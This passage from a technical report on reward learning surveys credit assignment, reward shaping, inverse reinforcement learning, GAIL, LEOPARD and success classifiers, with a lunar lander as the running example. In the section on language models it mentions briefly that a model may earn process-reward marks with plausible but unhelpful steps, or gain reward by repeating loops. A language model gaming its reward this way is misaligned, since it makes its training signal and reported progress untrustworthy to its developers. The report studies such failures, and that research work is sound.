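If braking gets 40% of the attention in a landing with a predicted return of 1, its target is 0.4. Since attention is never negative, every target in a clip has the same sign as the predicted return, Ĝ. If Ĝ is negative, even good braking before a late crash gets a negative target, as it would under equal sharing. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that this extra penalty can conflict with the preference loss.

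On a scale where an agent trained on the true reward scores 1, Hindsight PRIOR averaged 0.66 on robot-arm tasks and 0.59 on locomotion tasks, compared with 0.56 and 0.48 for PEBBLE, the method it extends. On a window-opening task, it did better with 20% of the answers wrong than PEBBLE did with none wrong. When Verma and Metcalf made λ so large that only the penalty mattered, the agent learned nothing; attention can indicate which moments matter but not whether they were good or bad.

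All the answers came from a synthetic rater that adds up the true rewards and gives every step equal weight. The gains therefore can't come from matching how people pay attention, and the assumption about people remains untested. Verma and Metcalf note that different people may find different moments important.

The search-based method weights each step by comparing it with expert trajectories. With 200 comparisons, it worked best when the weights were moderately uneven and got worse as they became more equal. This is direct evidence against sharing credit equally among steps, but the method needs demonstrations.

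*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) uses prediction to help learn a reward function, but does not divide a return among steps. A network learns to encode each state and action so that it can predict an encoding of the next state. It can train on every step the agent has taken, labelled or not. The reward is a linear function of the state-action encoding, so actions with similar consequences tend to get similar rewards.

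This saved many labels on a simulated two-legged walker. With 50 comparisons, the better version scored 0.66 and ordinary PEBBLE scored 0.21. PEBBLE needed 500 comparisons to reach 0.74. On two robot-arm tasks, however, one of the two versions collapsed because successive states looked so alike that the network could predict well by giving every state the same description. A craft that rests on the pad for hundreds of steps would produce similar data. The central assumption may also fail at touchdown, where a slightly higher speed can turn a landing into a crash.

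### Smoothness penalties

Another way to narrow the choice is to prefer rewards that change gradually. *SPLASH!* (2025) penalises the absolute first and second differences of the reward along each trajectory:

$$\sum_t |\hat r_{t+1}-\hat r_t| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_t |\hat r_{t+2}-2\hat r_{t+1}+\hat r_t|$$

Its training data skip many intermediate states, so the comparisons alone can't adjust the rewards for those states, and the penalty fills the gaps. Here is what it does to three ways of paying 1 point for the five-step landing:

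| Step rewards | First differences | Second differences |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty is largest for the true sparse reward and zero for equal sharing. The effect is milder in long flights because *SPLASH!* divides by the number of states. One jump in each of two 500-step flights adds only about 0.002 to the first penalty before its coefficient is applied. A small smoothness penalty is probably safe for a lander if people have compared enough touchdowns to outweigh it.

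*Guided Cost Learning* (2016) had already used a penalty of this kind, on the second derivative. For target-reaching tasks, it added a second penalty, which encourages the cost to fall at every step of a demonstration. The second penalty assumes steady progress, so it suits a straight descent better than one where the craft must first climb or move sideways to avoid an obstacle. Brown and colleagues also include a smoothness term, which the next section covers.

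### Rewards that depend on history

So far, the right reward for a step could depend on the current state and action alone, which makes it Markovian. The task "Stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off" needs a non-Markovian reward because the lander's eight state numbers don't include elapsed time. A lander at rest on the pad has the same state on its tenth step there as on its sixtieth, although the reward should differ.

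If the designer knows what to count, the solution is simple. Start a counter h at 0 and update it at each step:

$$h_{t+1} = \begin{cases}\min(h_t+1,\,50) & \text{if the craft is on the pad}\\ h_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The reward is Markovian again once the state includes h. The agent has to see h as well, because otherwise it can't tell when to take off.

Rewarding an ordinary landing doesn't require a counter, because giving 1 point for each step at rest encourages the craft to stay put. The reward needs memory when the order or number of events matters, such as when a bounce should reduce the reward even after the craft has settled. Kim and colleagues used 300 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot a double backflip, which requires counting rotations. An agent with a Markovian reward model failed to learn it.

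### Learning a hidden counter from episode labels

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, asked whether a program could discover such a counter by itself. They treat each trajectory as a labelled bag, an idea from a branch of machine learning in which a program sees labels for whole collections but never for the items inside. The bag is the flight, the items are its steps, and the label is its return. Training minimises the squared error of the total:

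$$\sum_i \Big(G_i - \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1})\Big)^2, \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

Here the program learns both the reward r̂ and the rule δ that updates the memory h. Early and colleagues compared four designs. Three of them use an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next:

- The plain network has no memory. It scores each step separately and adds up the scores.
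- The embedding LSTM reads the flight and predicts the return from its memory. The reward for a step is the change in predicted return when the network reads that step.
- The instance LSTM computes a reward from its memory at every step and adds up the rewards.
- The skip-connection LSTM does the same, but the current step also goes directly into the reward calculation, so the memory only has to hold the past.

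They tested these on four small navigation tasks and a modified Lunar Lander. The craft earns 1 point per step while it rests on the pad with both legs down. After 50 steps there, it should take off. It then earns 1 point per step if neither leg touches the ground and another if it is inside a target zone above the pad. The episode ends at step 500. A shaping reward of at most 0.2 per step encourages slow, stable flight.

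The plain network predicted the returns very poorly, as expected. Agents trained with each of the three LSTMs learned to land and stay on the pad, but only those trained with the skip-connection LSTM reliably learned to hover, earning up to about 200 points in the target zone. Agents trained with the other two almost never earned points there.

A reward model can predict returns accurately and still misjudge the rewards of individual steps. On the lander, the embedding LSTM had the lowest error on returns, about a third of the instance LSTM's, but its error on step rewards was about 13 times the instance LSTM's. A team that compared the models only on return error would have chosen the wrong one.

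Training was also unreliable. Early and colleagues trained ten models of each design on the lander and discarded the worse half. Most of the discarded models were stuck in a local minimum, a poor solution that small adjustments don't improve, with a typical error of about 145 points per flight. These models predicted more negative rewards, although the true rewards are never negative, and offset them with larger positive ones. The researchers had already used their knowledge of the true rewards to discourage negative predictions, which they couldn't have done in a task with a penalty for crashing. They also ranked the models by their error on step rewards, which human raters can't supply, though the error on returns would have been enough to identify most of the stuck models.

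The data also made the task easier. The programs learned from 9,762 flights, each labelled with its exact return under the true reward rather than a human judgement. The flights came from agents trained on the true reward, so they included successful landings and hovers, which random actions would almost never produce. The study is good evidence that a network can find a hidden counter in such data, but it doesn't show whether 500 human comparisons would be enough. The "uses history, equal weights" row in the table above is for Kim and colleagues' adaptation of this LSTM approach to human comparisons.

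A learned memory can also drift. In one of the navigation tasks, treasure gives a reward only if the agent has already picked up a key. When an agent without the key waited in the treasure zone, the model's memory slowly changed until the model gave a reward anyway. The researchers suspect this happened because the training data contained very few such episodes. This is a reason to include flights in the lander's training data where it waits in the wrong place or leaves the pad too early.

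### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Several of these methods move reward from the ending to earlier steps, which can help an agent learn or distract it from the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which additions are safe. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and add

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

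to the reward for moving from s to s′. Every policy that was optimal before remains optimal, and no new one becomes optimal. They also proved a converse: any other kind of addition can change the best policy unless we know more about the environment.

In a lecture on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at the goal. If each move forward also earns a bonus of 3 points, going forward and back gains 2 points and then loses 1, so the bicycle can keep gaining points without ever reaching the goal. If each state's potential is instead 3 higher than that of the state before it, moving back loses an extra 3 points. This cancels the bonus for moving forward, and the loop loses 2 points, as it did before the bonus was added.

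The proof uses the same cancellation. Adding F lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change. Over an undiscounted flight, only the first and last values of Φ remain, as in Lunar Lander.

That final Φ can make the agent prefer a worse ending when episodes can end in different ways. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent prefers the first ending whenever γ is above about 0.1. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends.

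Lunar Lander's standard reward doesn't do this. In the two flights worked out at the start, Φ was 20 after the landing and −186 just before the crash, so the shaping added 206 points to the 200-point gap between the endings. This is harmless because it favours landing. The standard reward also leaves out the γ in the formula. For an agent with γ = 0.99, this adds 0.01 × Φ to the reward at each step. A craft hovering at the starting height therefore loses about 1.4 points per step, which discourages it from staying there.

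A well-chosen potential can credit the moments that earned the outcome, which equal sharing fails to do. In the five-step example, Φ could be 1 while the craft is braking or low and slow, −1 while it falls too fast, and 0 everywhere else, including the end. Adding this shaping to the outcome-only reward, without discounting, gives the landing 1 for braking and 0 at touchdown. The flight that brakes and then tips over earns 1 for braking and −2 for the crash, which gives the correct total of −1. Potential-based shaping rewards the agent for reaching a promising state, rather than for being in one as equal sharing does, and takes the reward back if the agent then fails.

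The ideal potential is V*, the return a perfect agent would earn from each state. Klassen notes that this potential makes learning easy, because the best action then has a long-run value of 0 in every state. In a deterministic environment, the true reward plus this shaping equals the optimal advantage, the function that people's comparisons approximate if they judge decisions by regret. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that for several learning algorithms, shaping with Φ produces the same updates as using Φ as the initial estimate of each state's value. A good potential therefore gives the agent better initial estimates without changing which policy is optimal.

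### When a learned reward beats the true one

Agents trained on a learned reward sometimes earn more true reward than agents trained on the true reward itself. This can only happen if the agents trained on the true reward failed to find the best policy for it, so the learned reward was easier to learn from.

In Early and colleagues' lander task, agents with the skip-connection LSTM outscored agents that had the true reward and the true counter, most clearly at hovering. In the best of these models, the learned reward formed a funnel from the pad up to the target zone, which may guide the craft as shaping does. The reward was also higher in the upper half of the zone, where a craft that makes small random errors is less likely to drop out. This extra reward isn't potential-based, because the agent collects it at every step, so it changed the goal slightly and happened to help. The learned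 memory may also have been easier to use than the raw counter. The study didn't test these explanations separately.

The way researchers measure success can exaggerate the effect. Metcalf and colleagues report a score of 1.10 on a four-legged walking task, where 1 matches an agent trained on the true reward. But their score averages performance over all of training, so an agent can exceed 1 just by learning faster. Two rival methods without their prediction task also scored 1.10.

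There is no reason to expect a learned reward's errors to take the form of a potential, and Ng and colleagues proved that other errors can change the best policy. If a team can detect a successful landing automatically, it could keep that signal as the reward and use the learned function only as the potential Φ, set to zero at the end of each episode. A bad Φ might then slow learning, but it wouldn't make crashing or hovering the best policy.

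### Language models marked only at the end

A language model that solves a mathematics problem faces the same credit problem when a checker marks only its final answer. This outcome reward needs just one mark per solution, but it penalises the correct steps in a wrong solution as much as the mistake. A process reward marks each step, so it can locate the mistake, but someone has to supply the marks, and a model may learn to earn them with plausible steps that don't help solve the problem. Ordinary reward models trained on comparisons give meaningless scores to unfinished answers. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) addresses this by adding a penalty on the squared difference between the score at each intermediate point and the final score, which is held fixed in this term so that the early scores can't lower it. The score that minimises this penalty is the expected final score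 given the text so far. A second penalty keeps neighbouring scores consistent. Neither penalty needs extra labels. The change in score from one point to the next then estimates how much that piece of text helped, and because it is a difference in potential, a model can't gain reward by repeating a loop of steps.

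## Learning the reward from demonstrations, good and bad

If an agent crashes on every flight, feedback on those flights can't show it what a landing looks like. A pilot can provide an example by landing the craft once. A program can then search for a reward function that would explain why the pilot flew that way. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it infers a reward from behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning.

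The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts learning a reward from demonstrations with behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions. A copied policy has little to guide it in situations the demonstrator never met, but a reward can still apply there if it captures what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

### Why many rewards fit the same landing

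Suppose a perfect pilot lands every time. Here are four invented reward functions, with the return each gives to three kinds of flight:

| Reward function | Landing | Hovering | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Landing only | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Crashing better than hovering | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four rewards explain the pilot's behaviour, even the zero reward, which makes every flight equally good. Under the third reward, an agent that can't land yet would learn to crash quickly. More demonstrations of perfect landings can't rule this reward out, because they never show whether the pilot prefers hovering or crashing.

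How much we can learn about the reward from behaviour depends on what we assume about the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, discuss the three most common assumptions. One is that the demonstrator is optimal. Even complete knowledge of the policy is then compatible with reward functions that share the same best policy but rank all the others differently. The other two, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, both describe a demonstrator who usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones. If either is exactly right, complete knowledge of the policy determines how the true reward ranks all policies. This is because mistakes are informative. If a pilot occasionally hovers but almost never crashes, we can infer that crashing is worse than hovering.

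### The maximum-entropy objective

Under maximum causal entropy, the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha\, H(\pi(s_t))\big)\Big]$$

H is the entropy of the choice of action, and α sets how much it counts. With α = 1, the best policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

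The learner then looks for the reward parameters θ that make the n recorded actions most probable, which means minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

For example, suppose a lander's pilot has two decisions and there is no discounting. The pilot first chooses to hover, for a return of 0, or to descend. After descending, the pilot either brakes and lands, for a return of 1, or doesn't brake and crashes, for a return of −1. Solving the last decision first gives a braking probability of e/(e + e⁻¹) = 0.88 and a value of log(e + e⁻¹) = 1.13 for that decision. The pilot therefore descends with probability 0.76. Overall, 67% of flights land, 24% hover and 9% crash.

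There is a shortcut. In an environment without chance or discounting, the probability of a whole flight is proportional to the exponential of its return:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{G_\theta(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\text{all flights } \tau'} e^{G_\theta(\tau')}$$

For the landing this gives e¹/(e¹ + e⁰ + e⁻¹), which is again 67%. The gradient of the log-likelihood is now easy to read:

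$$\nabla_\theta \log P(\tau) = \nabla_\theta G_\theta(\tau) - \sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\,\nabla_\theta G_\theta(\tau')$$

Each training step raises the return of the demonstrated flight and lowers the return of every flight in proportion to its current probability. If all three outcomes start with a return of 0 and the program is given one landing, a step of size 1 raises the landing's return by 0.67 and lowers the other two by 0.33 each. The landing's probability rises from 33% to 58%, and another step takes it to 72%. Hovering and crashing stay tied, which is consistent with the table of reward functions.

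Z is hard to compute because it sums over every possible flight. Most methods avoid computing it by alternating between two steps. They train an agent on the current reward and use its flights as samples from the model, then adjust the reward so that the demonstrations score higher than those samples.

Maximum likelihood also tends to reward whatever the demonstrators did often, whether or not it was good. If a novice crashes in 60 of 100 attempts, hovers in 30 and lands in 10, the best fit scores a crash 1.8 points above a landing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) points out this weakness.

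### The adversarial variant

Adversarial imitation replaces the sum over all flights with a classifier. Santana describes the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which works as follows:

1. Record a set of states and actions from the expert. The expert isn't needed again.
2. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
3. Label the expert's steps y = 1 and the agent's y = 0, and train the discriminator D to minimise −y ln D − (1 − y) ln(1 − D).
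4. Give the agent a reward of −ln(1 − D) for each step and improve its policy by reinforcement learning.
5. Return to step 2.

In one cycle, the discriminator might score each of the agent's steps at 0.3, which gives a reward of 0.36 per step. The agent changes its behaviour until its steps score 0.7, which raises the reward to 1.20. Retraining the discriminator lowers the score to 0.5 and the reward to 0.69, and the agent has to improve again.

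If the agent ends up flying exactly like the expert, the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5 everywhere. Every step then gets a reward of 0.69, whether the craft is landing or hovering. A new agent trained on the finished discriminator would learn only to prolong the episode, which is the bias that absorbing states are meant to correct. GAIL is a good way to get a policy, but a team that wants a reward it can inspect and reuse needs another method.

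GAIL did better than behaviour cloning on a simulated humanoid, and the gap was widest with few demonstrations. But GAIL needs a great deal of trial and error in the environment, which is easy with a simulated lander and risky with a real one.

### What a landing adds to a pile of crashes

Suppose an agent has crashed 1,000 times. Comparing those attempts would only rank the crashes against each other, but one demonstrated landing can be ranked above all 1,000 without anyone watching the crashes. The demonstration also contains states the agent has never reached, such as being low, slow and upright above the pad, so the reward model can be trained on those states instead of extrapolating to them.

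But those 1,000 pairs all contain the same landing. If the pilot came in from the left, every pair is equally consistent with a reward for coming in from the left. A person can settle the question by comparing two landings that differ only in the direction of approach, which is a good reason to use both demonstrations and comparisons.

### How LEOPARD combines them

The usual way to combine demonstrations and comparisons is to train on the demonstrations first. The section on training the agent describes variations of this approach for Atari games. Brown and colleagues argue that training on comparisons afterwards can erase what the reward model learned from the demonstrations. Their method, LEOPARD (Learning Estimated Objectives from Preferences And Ranked Demonstrations), uses all the feedback throughout training.

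LEOPARD turns every piece of feedback into an ordering. A comparison places one segment above another. A good demonstration goes above everything the agent has done, and a bad one goes below it. If someone has ranked the demonstrations, those rankings count too. For a flight τ, let B(τ) be the set of flights that a given ordering places below it. The model treats the ordering as a series of choices, in which τ wins against everything in B(τ):

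$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\beta G(\tau)}}{e^{\beta G(\tau)} + \sum_{\tau' \in B(\tau)} e^{\beta G(\tau')}}$$

G is the return under the reward model and β is the rationality coefficient. When B(τ) contains only one flight, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The loss is the sum of −log P(τ) over all flights and orderings, plus a smoothness penalty.

Suppose β = 1 and the reward model assigns returns of 2 to a demonstrated landing, 0, 0 and −1 to three agent flights, and −2 to a demonstrated crash. The landing must rank above the other four flights, and its term in the loss is 0.29. The agent flights must rank above only the demonstrated crash, and their terms are 0.13, 0.13 and 0.31. The total loss is 0.86.

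Brown and colleagues prove that if the loss is at most ε, every flight scores higher than each flight ranked below it by more than −log(e^ε − 1)/β. At ε = log 2, or about 0.69, this bound is zero, so every pair must be in the right order. At ε = 0.01 and β = 1, every gap in score is at least 4.6.

Simpler losses don't have this property. One alternative only requires the demonstrations as a group to beat the agent's flights. Suppose a neat landing has a return of 5, a rough landing −5 and a crash 0. The group loss is 0.007, which looks nearly perfect, although the crash outscores the rough landing. An agent that has to learn rough landings before neat ones would then get stuck crashing. LEOPARD's loss for the same returns is more than 5.

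The smoothness penalty is the average squared change in reward from one step to the next. In a 250-step flight, a reward that switches from 0 to 1 at touchdown and stays there adds only 0.004, while a single reward of 100 on the last step adds about 40. The penalty therefore suits Brown and colleagues' lander task, which gives 1 point per step after landing, much better than a version that gives the whole reward at the end.

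Training begins with random flights and then repeats a cycle eight times:

1. Collect new comparisons, mostly of recent flights.
2. Add the latest flights to the pool of agent behaviour.
3. Fit the reward model to all the feedback, stopping once the loss has changed by less than 10% three times in a row.
4. Train the agent on the new reward. On the lander, this takes about 890,000 steps per cycle, or 3,600 flights.

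The experiments used simulated feedback, with no human participants. A synthetic rater compared pairs of segments, preferring one with a probability given by the logistic function of the difference in true reward. Good demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, and bad ones from agents trained on its negative. The rankings also came from the true reward. The bad demonstrations therefore show an agent trained to fail, which is quite different from a pilot who tries to land and narrowly misses.

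### LEOPARD's scores

Brown and colleagues ran each combination 16 times with different random seeds. The table gives the average final true return and its standard error:

| Feedback | Lunar Lander | Cliff Walking | Half Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | −163 ± 20 | −252 ± 2 | 4,960 ± 574 | 1,510 ± 491 |
| Good demonstrations | −34 ± 26 | 580 ± 199 | 5,020 ± 555 | 3,000 ± 390 |
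| Comparisons and good demonstrations | −140 ± 50 | 670 ± 116 | 5,650 ± 386 | 2,630 ± 322 |
| Good and bad demonstrations | −169 ± 107 | 883 ± 79 | 2,870 ± 609 | 754 ± 339 |
| All three | −120 ± 11 | 514 ± 133 | 3,640 ± 603 | 1,580 ± 296 |

The mixtures did not get extra feedback. The half-and-half mixture, for example, had half as many comparisons and half as many demonstrations as the single-type runs. So the drop from −34 to −140 means that, on the lander, the comparisons were less useful than the demonstrations they replaced, not that adding comparisons to a set of demonstrations does harm.

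Good demonstrations beat comparisons on the lander by 129 points, about four standard errors, so that difference is probably real. They lead the half-and-half mixture by less than two standard errors, and good and bad demonstrations together by just over one. The order of the other four rows could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

No lander score is positive, which is poor for a task where a good landing earns well over 200. With the numbers from the start of this report, a craft that comes to rest at step 150 would score about 260 in this version, and one that falls freely and crashes at step 60 would score about −205. An average of −34 could therefore mean landing in 37% of flights and crashing in the rest. It could also mean hovering until time runs out, which loses at most 75 points for main-engine fuel. The average alone doesn't show which happened, and Brown and colleagues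 don't report landing rates.

Cliff Walking shows the value of demonstrations more clearly. The agent loses 1 point per step and 100 for falling off the cliff, and gains 5 for each step at the goal. An agent that neither falls nor reaches the goal in 250 steps scores −250, so agents trained on comparisons alone almost certainly never reached it, even though the synthetic rater gave credit for getting closer. Agents given good demonstrations averaged 580, and the best possible score is about 1,170. The large standard error is roughly what we would expect if eight of 13 runs reached the goal quickly and the other five never did.

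There were 13 runs rather than 16 because Brown and colleagues removed outliers, defined as runs that scored below −3,000 in any cycle after the first. They removed three runs with good demonstrations, two with the half-and-half mixture, two with all three types, and none with the other combinations. Some of the removed runs may have recovered by the end. If the three with good demonstrations had all finished at −3,000, the average for good demonstrations would have been about −90.

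One baseline, DeepIRL, also beat LEOPARD there. DeepIRL is a maximum-entropy method with a neural network. In its best setting it averaged 849 ± 102 from demonstrations alone, and Brown and colleagues didn't remove any of its runs. It outscored LEOPARD in three of its four settings. The gap is only slightly more than one standard error, which is too small to show that DeepIRL is better, but it weakens the case for LEOPARD on this task.

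LEOPARD did better than the baselines elsewhere. On the lander task with demonstrations alone, DeepIRL's best score was −159 and an adversarial method's was −100. When comparisons were added to the demonstrations, LEOPARD beat the baselines by a wide margin on all four tasks.

Adding bad demonstrations lowered the scores on Half Cheetah and Ant, while the lander's scores are too noisy to tell. On Cliff Walking, adding them to good demonstrations raised the score from 580 to 883, but adding them to good demonstrations and comparisons lowered it from 670 to 514. Part of the problem may be that LEOPARD normally ranks everything the agent does above the bad demonstrations. An untrained lander crashes about as badly as a demonstrated crash, so this ranking is false, and the reward model can only fit it by using some irrelevant difference between the two. Brown and colleagues noticed this problem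 on Cliff Walking and ranked bad demonstrations there only below good ones. Cliff Walking is also the only task where good and bad demonstrations together scored higher than good ones alone.

Good demonstrations can cause a similar problem late in training, because LEOPARD has to score the agent's landings below the demonstrator's even once they are just as good.

### Failed demonstrations in other methods

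Two other methods got more out of failures. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, learn entirely from recordings. Their method, ContraDICE, looks at how often a policy visits each state and action. It keeps this distribution, d, close to that of the good demonstrations and away from that of the bad ones:

$$\min_d \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d \,\|\, d^{G}) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d \,\|\, d^{B})$$

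D_KL measures how far apart two distributions are. An objective that pushes away from something is usually hard to optimise, but Hoang and colleagues prove that this one stays convex if α is at most 1. At α = 1, it is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward log(dᴳ/dᴮ). Suppose "low and slow" takes up 20% of the steps in good flights and 2% in bad ones. Its reward is log 10, or about 2.3. A high descent that is equally common in both gets log 1, or zero, so only steps that differ in frequency between good and bad flights affect the total reward.

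On 18 datasets of running, hand and kitchen tasks, the learner had one good demonstration, ten bad ones and a large set of unlabelled recordings. Its average score was 78.8 without the bad demonstrations and 94.1 with them, while the demonstrators scored about 104. Two other methods that used the same bad demonstrations averaged only 19.5 and 9.2, so having bad demonstrations is not enough by itself. The experiment also made bad demonstrations rather more useful, because they came from the same source as most of the unlabelled recordings and the learner could use them to tell which recordings to discount.

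Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TW-CRL*, study tasks closer to landing, in which an agent can enter a trap state from which it can never reach the goal. A lander falling too fast to brake is in such a state, although it hasn't crashed yet. Training starts with successful demonstrations only, and the agent's own failures join the data as they occur. Each state at step t of a T-step flight gets a label of +w(t) if the flight succeeded and −w(t) if it failed, where

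$$w(t) = 1 - (1 - p_t)^{t}, \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{\alpha t}-1}{e^{\alpha T}-1}$$

Here p_t is the assumed chance of entering the goal or a trap at step t. It grows steeply towards the end of the flight. The reward model fits these labels by least squares. With T = 250 and α = 0.1, the weight is 0.007 at step 150, 0.74 at step 200 and almost exactly 1 from step 225. Most of the credit and blame goes to the last second or so, which seems about right for a landing.

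In the harder of two mazes with traps, TW-CRL averaged 201, compared with 114 for GAIL, the best of six other methods. In the easier one, reward maps showed that GAIL and a maximum-entropy method gave high rewards only to places the demonstrator had visited, and failed to identify the traps. Using both successes and failures worked better than using either alone, though only slightly in the easier maze.

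The labels can mislead the agent when failures outnumber successes. If two successful flights and 98 failed ones pass through the same state, each with a weight of 0.74, the best fit for that state is −0.71. The agent then learns to avoid a state it needs for landing. Drawing equal numbers of successes and failures for each update would fix this.

### When the learner has the wrong idea of the pilot

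All these methods assume something about how demonstrators behave. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) tested what happens when that assumption is wrong. In one task, a pilot lands a craft on a pad whose horizontal position varies and is the only unknown part of the reward. The learner assumes the pilot is near-optimal and picks the position that makes 10,000 recorded steps most probable.

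In one experiment, simulated pilots had wrong beliefs about how much sideways acceleration a unit of engine power produces. A pilot who expects too much acceleration uses too little power and comes down short of the pad. A learner that assumes the pilot's beliefs were correct tends to infer that the pad is where the craft came down. In another experiment, the pilots had completed only part of their training. In both cases, the error in the learner's estimate of the pad's position grew gradually as the pilots' behaviour diverged from the learner's assumptions.

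Hong and colleagues also collected flights from ten people, who tended to compensate too little for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled flights. The more of this policy they blended into the learner's model of the pilot, the more accurately the learner inferred the position.

Their theory gives a reason for this gradual pattern. If θ* is the true reward parameter, θ̃ the inferred one, π* the real pilot and π̃ the assumed one, then

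$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as θ increases, it can't become attractive again. Hong and colleagues show that without this condition, a pilot who differs only very slightly from the assumed one can cause a very large error, but they consider such pilots contrived.

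Skalse and Abate are much less optimistic. They object that the distance between two sets of reward parameters doesn't show how differently the rewards rank policies. For example, a tiny reward and its negative are close together, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders. Using a measure based on rankings, they prove that none of the common assumptions about demonstrators guarantees an accurate reward if the learner is even slightly wrong about the environment's dynamics or the discount factor.

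An error in the discount factor shows why. Adding potential-based shaping, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), to the reward doesn't change the demonstrator's behaviour, so the demonstrations can't reveal whether the reward includes it. But the shaping terms cancel only if γ is correct. If Φ is 10,000 and γ is off by 0.001, about 10 points per step are left over. The demonstrations don't limit the size of Φ, so this error can be arbitrarily large.

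These two results are compatible because Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, while the learner in Hong and colleagues' experiments already knew that the pilot wanted to land and only had to work out where. They also agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of the problem. The lander experiments are good evidence that a learner can infer one missing number despite an imperfect model of the pilot. They don't show that it could discover the goal of landing from pilots who usually crash, and the novice in the three-outcome example suggests that it might not.

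### How many demonstrations, and which

No study here establishes how many human landings are enough. Li and colleagues used 5 successful demonstrations in a simple maze, 10 for robot arms and 35 in the mazes with traps. Hoang and colleagues needed only one labelled success, but their unlabelled data contained 30 more, and behaviour cloning from the single success scored only 2.9. For a lander, 10 to 30 landings seems a sensible start. The team can hold back a few landings, check that the learned reward scores them above the agent's failures, and record more if it doesn't.

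The variety of the demonstrations probably matters more than their number. The landings should start with different pushes, approach from both sides and include recoveries from a bad tilt. Otherwise the reward model may learn the pilot's habits instead of the goal.

Several imperfect pilots can also reveal more about the reward than one. Kim and colleagues keep every reward function under which each demonstrator falls short of the best return by no more than a stated amount. Suppose the reward is w for landing on the pad plus 1 − w for touching down softly. One pilot always hits the pad but lands hard, and is stated to be within 0.4 of the best return, so w is at least 0.6. Another lands softly beside the pad and is stated to be within 0.7, so w is at most 0.7. Together they narrow w to between 0.6 and 0.7, even though neither has made a good landing. Two pilots with the same fault would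 have left a much wider range. The method depends on someone stating the shortfalls correctly, because a figure that is too low can exclude the true reward.

Failed demonstrations are most useful when they begin like successes and go wrong late, such as a good descent that ends with a caught leg. Deliberate crashes add little, since an untrained agent already produces plenty. Failures need to be labelled as failures, because otherwise a maximum-entropy learner will treat them as something the pilot wanted. They should rank below the successes, but not below everything the agent has done. Letting pilots practise first also helps, as does leaving the practice flights out of the good demonstrations.

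## Learning the reward from examples and labels of success

Only someone who can land a craft can demonstrate a landing, but most people can tell by looking whether a craft has landed. The simplest way to use that judgement is to train a classifier to estimate the probability that a state or clip shows a success, and to use that estimate as the reward.

### From labels to a reward

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard version of this method. A person labels each example state sₙ with yₙ = 1 for success or 0 for failure. A classifier g learns to estimate the probability of success by minimising the same cross-entropy loss as the discriminator in adversarial imitation, −y log g(s) − (1 − y) log(1 − g(s)), averaged over the examples. The agent's reward in state s is log g(s). For a landing craft, if g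 is 0.001 when the craft is high above the pad, 0.1 when it is low and slow, and 0.95 when it is at rest, the rewards are −6.9, −2.3 and −0.05. The logarithm turns the small rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.1 into a gain of 4.6 points, so the reward can guide an agent that is still far from landing.

This only works if the classifier's probability rises gradually, but a neural network's output often jumps from near 0 to near 1. Singh and colleagues smooth the jump with mixup, which trains the classifier on blends of examples. For example, a blend of 70% landed state and 30% high descent gets the label 0.7.

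The logarithm is never positive, so like log D it needs a fixed horizon to avoid favouring a quick crash.

### False alarms when landings are rare

Suppose 2% of the states an agent visits are true landings. The classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 states:

| | Classified as landed | Classified as not landed |
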